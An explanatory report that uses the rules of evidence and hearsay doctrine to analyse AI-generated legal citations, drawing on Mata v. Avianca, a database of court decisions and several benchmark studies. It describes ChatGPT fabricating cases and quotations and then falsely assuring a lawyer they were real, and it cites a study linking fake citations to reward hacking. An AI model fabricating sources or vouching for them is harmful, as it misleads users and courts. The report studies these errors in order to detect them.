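# Rules of evidence as a guide to tracing the sources of AI-generated claims

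## Background: how courts decide what to rely on, and how AI systems cite

Rules of evidence determine what a court may consider when deciding a disputed fact. They deal largely with secondhand material, such as a statement by someone who is not in court, a document that one side calls a forgery, or an object that several people have handled. Someone who reads a cited answer from an AI system is in a similar position, because they have not seen the source it cites. The source may not support the answer, and sometimes it does not exist.

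### Mata v. Avianca

In the best-known example, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the federal trial court in Manhattan to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyers replied on March 1, 2023, that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period. They cited several earlier decisions, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly from the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

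Steven Schwartz, who wrote the reply, had taken the cases from ChatGPT. His firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases, and he assumed that the chatbot was "like a super search engine." Judge P. Kevin Castel reviewed the prompts in *Mata v. Avianca*. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline, which it did without citing any cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings, and more cases, and ChatGPT generated descriptions of decisions that no court had made. Schwartz never had the full text of any of them. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document under penalty of perjury without reading any of the cases in it.

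Schwartz tried to check *Varghese* by looking up its citation. He could not find the case and told himself that it might be unpublished or hard to get. He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and whether the other cases were fake. ChatGPT answered that the cases were real and available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. It is not clear when this exchange took place. Schwartz suggested in his first affidavit that he had asked before relying on the answer, but in a later declaration he said that he had asked after the court threatened sanctions. Castel held the change in his account against him.

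Avianca's lawyers took two weeks to spot the problem. On March 15 they told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support the points at issue. The court searched for the cases itself, could not find them all either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. On April 25 he filed excerpts, which ChatGPT had also written. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that *Varghese* was not a ruling of that court. Its docket number belonged to another case. The text first described the plaintiff as apparently a widow suing over a death, and a little later as a man who had lost his seat on an overbooked flight.

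The two lawyers and their firm jointly owed a $5,000 penalty, and they had to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Castel imposed the sanctions under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which makes lawyers answerable for what they file, rather than under the rules of evidence. He found bad faith largely because the lawyers stood by the cases after repeated warnings, and wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted the truth in March or April. Such cases now number in the thousands, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

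The judge attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his own as an appendix, watermarked with a warning not to cite it. According to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both initially took in its full text, with links from its citations to other fake cases. This made ChatGPT's earlier claim that *Varghese* was on both services correct, in a sense, but the publishers removed the text within a few days.

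### Letting evidence in and believing it

Lawyers call the party who offers a piece of evidence its proponent and the party against whom it is offered the opponent. Before a jury can consider the evidence, the proponent has to satisfy the judge that it is admissible. The jury, or the judge in a trial without one, then decides the evidence's weight, which is how much it should count.

The bar for admitting evidence is low. Under Rule 401, in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters more or less probable. Relevant evidence is admissible unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule excludes it. The jury need not believe admitted evidence, and Rule 104(e) preserves the opponent's right to show the jury why it shouldn't.

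Judges sometimes confuse the two questions. Many courts had been treating the requirements of Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, as matters of weight for the jury, when they were conditions that the judge had to enforce. Judge Jesse Furman (2026), writing for the committee that drafts changes to the federal rules, explained in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that this was part of the reason for a 2023 amendment.

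The distinctions between authenticity, reliability and truth matter even more for AI output. An item is authentic if it is what its proponent says it is. A source or process is reliable to the extent that one can trust it to produce true statements. A statement is true if things are as it describes them. Any one of these can hold without the others. Suppose a parking machine's clock drifts by several minutes a day until someone resets it. A ticket from that machine is authentic because the machine printed it, but the machine is an unreliable guide to the time. The time on the ticket may still be right if the driver arrived just after a reset, and the time on a forged ticket could be right too.

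These are easy to confuse in AI citations because a working link feels like proof. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, presented a story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary in a Harvard journal on misinformation, traces the claim to an April Fool's article. The article was authentic because the publication really had run it, and anyone who followed the citation would have found the claim there.

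### Two standards of proof

How sure must the judge be before letting an item in? The answer depends on the question, and the federal rules use two standards.

The more demanding standard is "more likely than not," which lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence. The judge weighs what both sides have offered and must personally find that it favors the proponent, even if only slightly. The less demanding standard is evidence "sufficient to support a finding," which is met if a reasonable jury could be persuaded, even if the judge is not.

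A message can meet the lower standard but fail the higher one. Suppose a family receives a voicemail from someone who gives their son's name and asks for money. The voice resembles his, and the caller mentions the dog. A sensible person could conclude that the son left the message, which satisfies the lower standard, so the parents should at least play it to the rest of the family. Deciding whether to send the money calls for the higher standard. The parents have to weigh everything they know, including that their son was on a plane at the time with his phone off, and decide whether the caller was probably him.

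The Supreme Court applied the lower standard in *Huddleston v. United States* (1988). The defendant was on trial over stolen videotapes, and the prosecution wanted the jury to hear that he had also sold televisions from the same supplier. Those sales were relevant only if the televisions were stolen too, which nobody had directly proved. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for a unanimous Court, held that the jury could reasonably infer this from the low price, the large quantity, the defendant's lack of a bill of sale, and his involvement in selling other stolen goods. The trial judge did not have to reach that conclusion himself.

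Courts hold the reliability of an expert's methods to a higher standard, "more likely than not," than the authenticity of a document, even though a forged document can do as much damage as a bad expert. The drafting committee explains in U.S. Courts' *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026) that on some questions a jury is ordinarily as well placed as the judge to decide, with little risk that the evidence will mislead it. Jurors can compare signatures, for example, but they are much less able to tell whether a laboratory method works. Judges currently have to know the "more likely than not" standard from case law, and the draft would write it into Rule 104. U.S. Courts (2026) is taking comments until February 15, 2027.

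A person checking an AI answer can borrow this division of labor, with some care. Asking whether a source could be real is a reasonable way to decide if a citation is worth looking up, but a poor way to decide whether to repeat the claim, because the fabricated case *Varghese* would have passed that test.

### How a language model comes to cite something

AI systems can add citations to their sentences in three different ways, and the citations usually look the same in each case.

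The model may write a citation from what it absorbed in training. A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. Training produces a set of numerical weights, and the model can't use them to look up a page of the original text. If the training text repeated a famous citation thousands of times, the model will probably reproduce it correctly. The training text has much less on an obscure point, but the *form* of a citation is still easy to predict, so the model can produce a well-formed citation to a source that doesn't exist. *Varghese* had parties, a docket number, a volume and page in the Federal Reporter, and the names of three real judges (one of whom belonged to a different circuit). When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, the answer came from the same process that had produced the case, so it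 was no check.

Alternatively, the system may retrieve documents before it writes. Software turns the user's question into a search, fetches passages that seem relevant, and adds them to the text that the model reads. The model then writes an answer and cites the passages it used. Many chatbots now work this way when they search the web, and Schwartz thought he was using roughly this kind of system. Retrieval makes a cited source much more likely to exist. But the search can fetch the wrong passage, and the model can misread the right one or fill a gap from its training with no change in its confident tone. The UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that measured hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that use retrieval. The system may also report a document accurately when the document itself is wrong, as with the bees.

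Finally, the system may write the sentence first and find a citation for it afterward. A separate step searches for documents that resemble the finished claim and attaches the best match. The document is real and may well support the claim, but the citation is not *faithful*, meaning that it does not point to something the system relied on in producing the claim. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the claim is true, provided that the source supports it, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know why the system produced the claim, or who takes the citation as a sign that the system searched before answering. There is also a risk of bias, since a search for support tends to find support. Schwartz's prompts followed this order, asking first for the argument and then for cases in favor of it.

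One answer can mix all three. A system might cite two references it retrieved and a third from training, and a later step might attach a fourth.

### Three ways a citation fails

The fake *Varghese* opinion cites other decisions, which Castel also looked up. Together they show every kind of citation failure relevant to this report.

A **fabricated citation** points to a source that does not exist. *Varghese* relies on *Holliday v. Atlantic Capital Corp.*, but the case at the cited volume and page is *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*. Some fabricated citations include real details. *Varghese* cites a 2008 appeals court decision called *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, which does not exist, although the Supreme Court decided a real case of that name in 1996.

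A **false quotation** attributes words to a real source that does not contain them. *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng* is a real case, but it does not contain the passage on the purpose of the Montreal Convention that *Varghese* attributes to it. The Supreme Court decided *Tseng* in January 1999, before the Convention was adopted that May.

A **misrepresented source** is a real source cited for something it does not say, with or without quotation marks. *Varghese* cites *In re Rimstat* on the effects of bankruptcy, but *Rimstat* is about sanctioning lawyers under Rule 11.

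Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions on the subject, sorts the errors in *Mata* into ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Some of these errors take much more work to catch than others. A search exposes most fabricated citations within minutes. Catching a false quotation requires a copy of the source and a text search. To catch a misrepresented source, someone has to read it and understand what it decided.

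The same problems occur outside law. Axios, in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), noted that *The New York Times* had found invented or misattributed quotations in a published book about AI and truth. According to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*, a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University scanned about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found that the rate of made-up references had risen more than twelvefold since 2023.

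### How far the comparison goes

Courts are a useful guide here because they have had to specify who must show that a document is genuine, and how convincingly. If they leave this vague, one side will object and a judge will have to rule. Over time they have separated questions that people tend to treat as one, and they have usually written down their reasons.

But the rules have purposes besides accuracy. Rule 102 lists fairness and the avoidance of needless expense alongside finding the truth, and several rules exclude evidence that any researcher would want. If a shop repairs its stairs the day after a customer falls, Rule 407 bars the customer from using the repair to prove negligence. The usual justification is that owners should not hesitate to fix things. Other rules exclude settlement offers and withdrawn guilty pleas. In criminal cases, the rules also take account of the defendant's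 rights. According to Furman, the committee's pending change to Rule 609 is meant to keep the threat of old convictions from deterring defendants who want to testify. Someone tracing the source of an AI-generated claim has no reason to copy any of these exclusions.

The rules also rely on an opponent. A trial can tolerate a low bar for authentication partly because the other side has a strong incentive to attack whatever clears it. This worked in *Mata*, where Avianca's lawyers looked up the citations because their client would gain if any were bad. Most people reading an AI system's answer have no opponent to do this, so the citations go unchecked unless they check them themselves.

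## How AI-assisted court filings go wrong

Court filings are one of the few places where people regularly look up the citations that AI systems produce, and when a citation is bad, the court often explains the problem in a written decision. Evidence on how AI citations fail comes from these decisions and from controlled tests, in which researchers ask AI tools legal questions and grade the answers. Neither source shows what share of AI-assisted filings contain an error.

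### The Charlotin database

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began his database in April 2025. According to Robert, he had realized there was little data on whether fake citations were a problem in court. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

Each entry is a court decision, so a decision about a brief with six fake cases counts once. Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on false AI output. An accusation from the other side is normally not enough, but he makes exceptions. He listed *Mendez v. City of Topeka* even though the court did not determine whether the plaintiff's brief contained anything false. With the entry, he included a report from his own citation-checking software, which had found at least two false items.

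He sorts the errors into fabricated material, false quotations, misrepresented sources and outdated advice, which includes citing a case that a later court overturned. He also records who used the AI and which tool, although courts often don't find out. For the 50 decisions dated January 9 to 23, 2026, the database names a product only three times.

Fabricated material appears in 47 of those 50 decisions, misrepresented sources in 17 and false quotations in 10, with some decisions involving two or three types. Fabrication is the only problem in 26 decisions. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) also ranked fabricated citations as the most common type in a catalog of over 400 incidents up to mid-December 2025, and listed misrepresented precedents among the other frequent types.

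The database has grown quickly. It held 116 cases from 12 countries in May 2025, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted. By December 29 it held 712, and courts had issued about 90% of those decisions that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Heise's *AI hallucinations in court* put the total at more than 1,300 in April 2026. The total was 2,184 on October 10, including 1,492 from the United States, and Robert reported 2,334 on November 23. The American share is high partly because US court records are easier to access.

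Robert's case counts for 2026 fall each quarter, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth, and Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. But some of the drop is probably due to delays in finding cases. Subtracting the four quarterly figures from the total of 2,334 leaves 944 cases from before 2026, though the database held only 712 at the end of December 2025, so more than 200 older cases must have come to light afterward. If late additions raise the counts for the second half of 2026 in the same way, the third quarter could end up level with the first two, so it is too early to say that the peak has passed.

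### Lawyers and people without lawyers

Most of the people in the database represented themselves. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) counted the database's American entries on July 27, 2026. Of the 524 from 2025, 308 involved self-represented people and 208 involved lawyers. Of the 668 from 2026 up to that date, the numbers were 405 and 256. The self-represented share was about 60% in both years, and judges and expert witnesses accounted for nearly all of the rest.

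A separate British list, Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, has a similar majority of people without lawyers. Lee, a barrister, provisionally attributed 64 of the 100 entries to them and 18 to lawyers or their teams. The other 18 were mixed or unclear. The list includes suspected and disputed errors, and Lee warns that the percentages do not establish which group makes more mistakes. Establishing that would require knowing how many people in each group use AI, which neither list records.

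People without lawyers can be expected to have more trouble with AI-generated citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points out that they usually lack access to the commercial databases where a lawyer would look up a case. The free American alternative, CourtListener, is incomplete, so an American judge can't assume that a free search will show whether a case exists. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, with generally complete coverage of decisions since 2001, and an Ontario tribunal has said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII."

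Lawyers whose filings contain errors blamed on AI mostly work alone or in small firms. Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, studied 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which the court or the other side blamed AI for errors in a lawyer's filing. She took the cases from Charlotin's database, then used court records and firm websites to find out where the lawyers worked. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 65 were lawyers practicing alone and 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, together 90% of the total. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 64 cases and the defendant in 35. Five lawyers appeared more than once, including one whom courts faulted in four cases within 30 days.

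Pfefferkorn does not compare these figures with the makeup of the profession, which she describes as dominated by small and solo practices. So the 90% figure does not show that a lawyer in a small firm is more likely to file a fake citation than one in a large firm. Small firms may simply file most of the lawsuits. She thinks heavy caseloads and limited support staff contribute, which is plausible, but her data can't separate the two explanations.

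The AI tool was identified in only 34 of the 114 cases. ChatGPT was named in 18, tools from Westlaw in six, Anthropic's Claude in five, Microsoft's Copilot in four, and Google's Gemini and tools from LexisNexis in three each. These counts partly reflect each tool's popularity, but the Westlaw and LexisNexis cases also show that paying for a specialist legal product did not prevent the problem. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a later example, a federal case from October 2026 in which the author of the filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

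### The missing denominator

A count of bad filings doesn't show how often AI-assisted filings go wrong, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are. Most people who use AI to write a brief don't disclose it.

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 documented American cases with the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, a rate of about one in 42,000. Clio sells software to law firms. Many of those 40 million cases had no AI-written brief, and many probably had no legal brief at all. The 955 is also too low, because it leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed, that a lawyer quietly withdrew, or that the court ignored. Both problems make the rate look smaller. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." He may well be right, but the database can't show whether he is.

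Changes in the count are hard to interpret for the same reason. The number of decisions could rise because models got worse, because more people used them, or because judges started checking filings. It could also fall while errors stayed common, if courts stopped writing about them.

Researchers could estimate how many filings people wrote with AI and then check the citations in a random sample. *The New Pro Se* (2026) covers part of the first step for federal complaints by self-represented people. Its sample has 12,451 cases, including 5,167 from after generative AI arrived. Among complaints not on standard forms, those flagged as AI-written had a median citation density about 37% higher than unflagged ones from the same period. More citations mean more chances of a bad one, but the comparison does not show how many citations were real.

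### Testing the tools directly

Controlled tests can produce an error rate, because the researchers choose the questions and grade every answer. In an early and much-quoted 2024 study, Matthew Dahl and colleagues asked general-purpose chatbots about federal court cases. Later accounts of the results differ. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, says the chatbots gave false answers to between 58% and 82% of legal queries, while *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) gives 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Meta's Llama 2.

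Some of these questions were very hard for a model without a database. In one task, the chatbot received only a case's citation and year and had to state the court's main holding. Dahl's team judged these answers by whether two outputs contradicted each other, rather than by reading the cases. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the answers by hand and could confirm only 42 as correct. These figures come from models that are now several generations old.

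Legal publishers responded to such results by promoting retrieval. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that retrieval reduced hallucinations (false AI output) "to nearly zero." In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested that claim on Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. They publicly registered their 202 questions before running them, so that they could not pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong.

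Eighty were ordinary research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy were about law specific to a place or time, such as points on which appeals courts disagree. Thirty were about simple facts, like who wrote an opinion. The other 22 rested on a false premise. One of these was a request for a case holding that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels.

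The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals and answers without citations as incomplete. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on one in three. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions, Westlaw's tool on about 41% and Ask Practical Law AI on 19%.

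The hallucination rate makes a tool that often declines to answer look more reliable than it is. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, and nearly half of the rest contained a hallucination. Longer answers raise the rate because they contain more that could be wrong. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI.

Most of the errors Magesh and colleagues describe involve real sources. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the Court held. It also reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on federal law, which is impossible. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited the case that had struck it down.

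All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which had no access to documents in this test. The exact percentages depend partly on the grader, the questions and the product versions. When another grader independently marked 48 of the answers, the two gradings agreed 85% of the time, so people who know the law can disagree about roughly one answer in seven. The researchers chose questions to probe weaknesses of retrieval and ran them between March and May 2024.

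### Tests of newer systems

In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with lawyers on 200 questions about US law. An answer counted as accurate only if it was substantively correct and had no incorrect elements. According to figures on Xira, the AI products scored between 79% and 81%, an error rate of about 20%, while the lawyers scored 71%, an error rate of 29%.

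Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that key companies did not take part and that at least one major vendor took the test but did not want its results published. If vendors tend to withhold bad results, the published scores are better than those of the market as a whole.

Liu and colleagues ran the most useful test of how citation errors have changed over time. They gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default for free ChatGPT users, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and checked more than 8,000 case citations. A citation failed if the case did not exist or if the name belonged to one case and the volume and page number to another. About 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 models failed. The failure rate fell to 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1.

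Part of the explanation may be that the models began citing less famous cases. The cases that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited elsewhere a median of over 500 times, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. Newer models also put more citations in each document. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so the test doesn't cover the models that people have used for most of 2026.

| Test | What it tested | What counted as an error | Result |
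|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues | General chatbots, in a 2024 study | A false answer about a federal case | 58% to 82% or 88% of answers |
| Magesh and colleagues | Three retrieval products, spring 2024 | A false statement or an unsupportive source | 17% to 33% of answers |
| Vals AI | ChatGPT and three legal products, 2025 | Any incorrect element | 19% to 21% of answers |
| Liu and colleagues | Eight ChatGPT models, late 2023 to late 2025 | A nonexistent or mismatched case | About 25%, then 1.23%, then 6.57% of citations |

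Only the last row of the table compares different generations of a system on the same prompts. It shows that invented cases became much rarer between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and that the improvement then partly reversed. The rows together do not form a trend over time, partly because the studies measured different things. A rate per citation will look much lower than a rate per answer, because one answer can contain many citations. Liu and colleagues also did not count real cases that the model misdescribed, which were a large part of what Magesh and colleagues found.

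Fabrication rates also depend on how researchers count citations they can't check. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives a fabrication rate of 17.87% for legal prompts with neutral wording, but its main analysis does not count unverifiable citations as fabricated. Legal citations were unverifiable almost a hundred times as often as academic ones, so the true rate could be higher. The fabrication rate jumped when the prompt signaled that the user expected citations, partly because the models then cited more. Legal prompts with that signal produced 1.94 citations per answer, compared with 1.23 for academic prompts.

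### From one answer to a whole brief

A brief usually depends on several answers, and each one adds to the risk of error. Suppose that a lawyer relies on ten answers, that each has a 17% chance of containing an error, and that an error in one doesn't affect the chance of an error in another. The chance that all ten are free of errors is 0.83¹⁰, or about 16%, which leaves an 84% chance of at least one error. At Westlaw's error rate of 33%, that chance is 98%.

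Real errors are not independent, because some areas of law are harder for these tools than others and a brief tends to stay in one area. If half of all briefs involve easy questions, with a 4% error rate, and half involve hard ones, with a 30% rate, the average rate is still 17%. But about a third of the easy briefs and nearly all of the hard ones contain an error, or about 65% of briefs overall. This is a smaller share than if errors were independent, because the errors are concentrated in the hard briefs.

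Lawyers can reduce the risk further by checking the answers. A lawyer who catches four out of five errors lowers the error rate to 3.4% per answer, but a brief that uses ten answers still has about a 29% chance of containing a mistake. Some errors also never reach the brief because the lawyer doesn't use that part of the answer.

The way lawyers use the tools may push in the other direction. Researchers ask a question once and grade the answer, but an advocate wants authority for one side and may keep rephrasing the question until the tool supplies some, as Schwartz did in *Mata*. False answers can easily sound more helpful than true ones, and the advocate then puts the answers that sounded most helpful in the brief.

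### Are invented cases giving way to misdescribed ones?

Some judges believe that the typical error has changed. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026), writing for the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, said that AI errors now often take the form of invented quotations or legal points credited to real cases, which are harder to recognize than fake cases. She gave no figures for this change, but the brief before her contained 16 made-up quotations, 15 from court decisions and one from the other side's brief. It also contained five other misstatements of law or fact, including a claim that *Lewis v. Brown & Root* reversed an award of sanctions that the court had actually affirmed.

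The tests offer some support for her view. Retrieval products link to real documents, so their errors are likely to involve misdescribing a source rather than inventing one. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) ran into this problem with the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools. Asked whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense, a tool might report that the state's courts are split and cite a case that "does not say what the AI assistant said it says."

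Charlotin's database suggests that misdescribed cases had not largely replaced invented ones by early 2026. Just three of the 50 decisions from January 2026 involved only real sources. Misdescribed cases are also not new, since there were already several in *Mata*.

This is weaker evidence against a shift than it looks, because the database contains only errors that somebody caught. Misdescribed cases are harder to catch than invented ones, so the database would be slow to show an increase in them. A shift is likely in what the legal research products generate, but nobody has shown one in court filings. To test for one, researchers would have to check every citation in random samples of briefs from different years, whether or not anyone had complained.

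Automated checking could cause the shift even if the models used for drafting stay the same. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs and asked AI models with access to legal and web searches to find them. All but the smallest model found more than 80% of the nonexistent and mismatched cases. GPT-5 did about as well or better on false quotations and misdescribed cases, but weaker models found only around half of these. A lawyer who checks a draft with one of the weaker models will therefore remove most of the invented cases but leave many of the subtler errors.

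The checkers also raise false alarms. Only 41% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained a planted error, compared with 76% for Anthropic's Claude Code running the Opus 4.8 model. But Claude Code found only 63% of the planted errors, while GPT-5 found 84%. Some of the apparent false alarms were real mistakes. The briefs were written before 2022, without chatbots, and the checkers found more than ten citation mistakes that the lawyers had made themselves.

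## Find the original maker of the claim: what the hearsay rule is for

A cited source can be real and support the claim even though its author was only repeating what someone else had written. Suppose a consultant writes in a report to a town council, "The island ferry broke down 14 times last year." The consultant took the figure from an AI system's summary of a news site. The news site had summarized the repair log of the ferry's engineer, the only person in this chain who was on board when the engine stopped. To find out whether the figure is right, someone has to ask the engineer or check the log.

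Under the hearsay rule, courts keep out many secondhand statements unless the person who made them comes to court and answers questions, which pushes lawyers to find that person.

### What counts as hearsay

Under Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a statement is something a person asserts in speech, in writing, or through conduct meant as an assertion, such as pointing to a suspect in a lineup. The person who made it is the declarant. The statement is hearsay if the declarant did not make it while testifying at the current trial or hearing, and a party offers it to prove what it asserts. Rule 802 bars hearsay unless a statute or another rule allows it.

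The same words can be hearsay for one purpose and not for another. The drafters' notes to the rules, in the *United States Code* (2013 edition), mention a dispute over why General Motors had canceled a dealer's franchise. The dealer blamed its refusal to use an affiliated finance company, and General Motors pointed to letters of complaint from customers. The letters were not hearsay, because they could explain the decision even if every complaint in them was unfounded.

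AI output works the same way. Judge Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling in *Mata* to show what the lawyers had filed, and for that purpose it did not matter that the opinion was false. A researcher can quote a chatbot's answer to show what chatbots generate. But anyone who relies on the answer for the fact it states needs to check it.

### Four dangers and three safeguards

The usual account lists four ways a person's statement can go wrong, and the drafters trace it to Edmund Morgan's 1948 article *Hearsay Dangers and the Application of the Hearsay Concept*. The ferry engineer might have misperceived what happened and logged a false alarm as a breakdown. If he filled in the log at the end of each month, he might have misremembered. The word "breakdown" might be ambiguous, and he might have counted a broken toilet as one. Or he might have been insincere and padded the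 count to get a new engine.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence's *Preliminary Note on Hearsay*, an early version of the drafters' notes, treats insincerity as part of the other dangers. A witness who invents an event never perceived it and has no memory of it, so the effect on the jury is much the same as with an honest mistake. But it is useful to keep lying separate when tracing a claim, because one catches a mistake by looking at the conditions in which the person saw and wrote things down, and a lie by looking for a motive.

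Tribe (1974), in *Triangulating Hearsay*, arranged the dangers on a triangle. The lower left corner is what the declarant said or did, the top is what the declarant believed, and the lower right corner is the event itself. A listener has to rule out ambiguity and insincerity to get from the words to the belief, and faulty memory and perception to get from the belief to the event. If the inference can run along the bottom of the triangle, without depending on what the declarant believed, there is no hearsay problem. This is why the complaints to General Motors were not hearsay.

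Tribe's example shows how easy it is to miss that a piece of evidence depends on someone's belief. In 1971 the United States was about to test a nuclear weapon on Amchitka, an island in Alaska. James Schlesinger, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that he was taking his wife and daughters to the site. The trip is evidence that the test was reasonably safe only if Schlesinger believed it was and had good grounds for that belief, though it looks like direct evidence. He apparently wanted to calm public fears, so he may have gone without believing the test was safe. If he did believe it, he may have misread or forgotten some of the data.

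Trials have three safeguards against these dangers. Witnesses take an oath, testify in front of the opponent and whoever is deciding the case, and face cross-examination. The drafters considered cross-examination the most important, though they described its power to expose errors as a "belief, or perhaps hope." They thought the oath had become less effective. The *Preliminary Note* cites several eminent judges who all thought it important to watch a witness's manner but had great difficulty describing what to look for.

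*Testing Tribe's Triangle* (Sevier, 2015) recounts the 1603 treason trial of Sir Walter Raleigh, which shows a limit of cross-examination. The Crown relied on a confession by Baron Cobham, Raleigh's alleged co-conspirator. Raleigh believed that Cobham had retracted it and asked to question him, but the Crown refused to produce Cobham, who was in a cell nearby. Its one live witness was a boat pilot named Dyer, who testified that a Portuguese man in Lisbon had told him that Raleigh and Cobham would cut the king's throat. Questioning Dyer could show whether he had heard the man correctly, but not how the man knew, or whether he knew anything. A reader who asks a chatbot for more detail about a source is in a similar position, because the chatbot may be able to quote the source at greater length but usually can't find out how the source's author knew.

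### Why machine output falls outside the rule

In January 2003, Border Patrol agents arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado at night in a remote area near the Mexican border. Prosecutors charged him with illegally reentering the United States. He testified that he was still in Mexico, waiting for instructions from a smuggler, and that the agents must have crossed the border by mistake. One agent had recorded the coordinates on a handheld GPS device. The prosecution showed a Google Earth image with a digital tack north of the border, labeled with the same coordinates. The defense lawyer could ask the agent whether she had recorded the coordinates accurately, but not about the tack, because she had not created it. He objected that it was hearsay.

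Judge Kozinski (2015), writing for the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado*, disagreed. He accepted that the tack asserted that those coordinates were at that spot. If a person had placed and labeled it by hand, it would have been "classic hearsay," like an X on a paper map marked "hidden treasure." Nobody at trial had explained where the tack came from, so the judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth, got an identical tack, and concluded that the program had placed it. Rule 801 covers only a *person's* assertions, so the tack was not a statement and could not be hearsay. Kozinski acknowledged that machines malfunction and people tamper with them, but treated these as questions of authentication, which the defense had not raised.

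The judges' test worked because Google Earth puts the same coordinates in the same place each time. It would be less useful for a language model, which can give different answers to the same question. A model can also repeat the same wrong answer, so a matching answer would not prove much either.

The committee that drafts changes to the federal rules expects AI output to fall outside the hearsay rule too, but for a different reason. Furman's May 2026 report explains that cross-examination is the solution to hearsay, and an AI process cannot be cross-examined. A user can question a chatbot, but when Schwartz asked one about *Varghese*, he only got another false answer. Cross-examining a witness works partly because the witness may remember the event and can go to prison for lying about it.

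English law is stricter about some machine output. Under section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, if the accuracy of a machine's representation of a fact depends on information a person supplied, the output is admissible in a criminal case only with proof that the information was accurate. An AI summary of a news page depends on what the journalist wrote, so by the same logic the reader would need to go back to the journalist.

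### Roth's reply: machines have credibility too

Andrea Roth, in *Machine Testimony* (2017), agrees that machine output is not hearsay, but she objects that courts then treat it like a physical object. Jurors can judge a knife's size and shape by looking at it, but they can't judge the accuracy of a breath-alcohol reading that way. Its accuracy depends on the machine, just as the reliability of testimony depends on the witness.

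Roth rejects some litigants' argument that the programmer is the real declarant, because someone who builds a machine to report events has not witnessed those events. She cites a case about a gas chromatograph that had tested a driver's blood. The defendant wanted to treat its readings as statements by the laboratory's technicians, but the court pointed out that the technicians could know what was in the blood only by reading the machine's printout. Similarly, no OpenAI employee asserted that *Varghese* was a real case.

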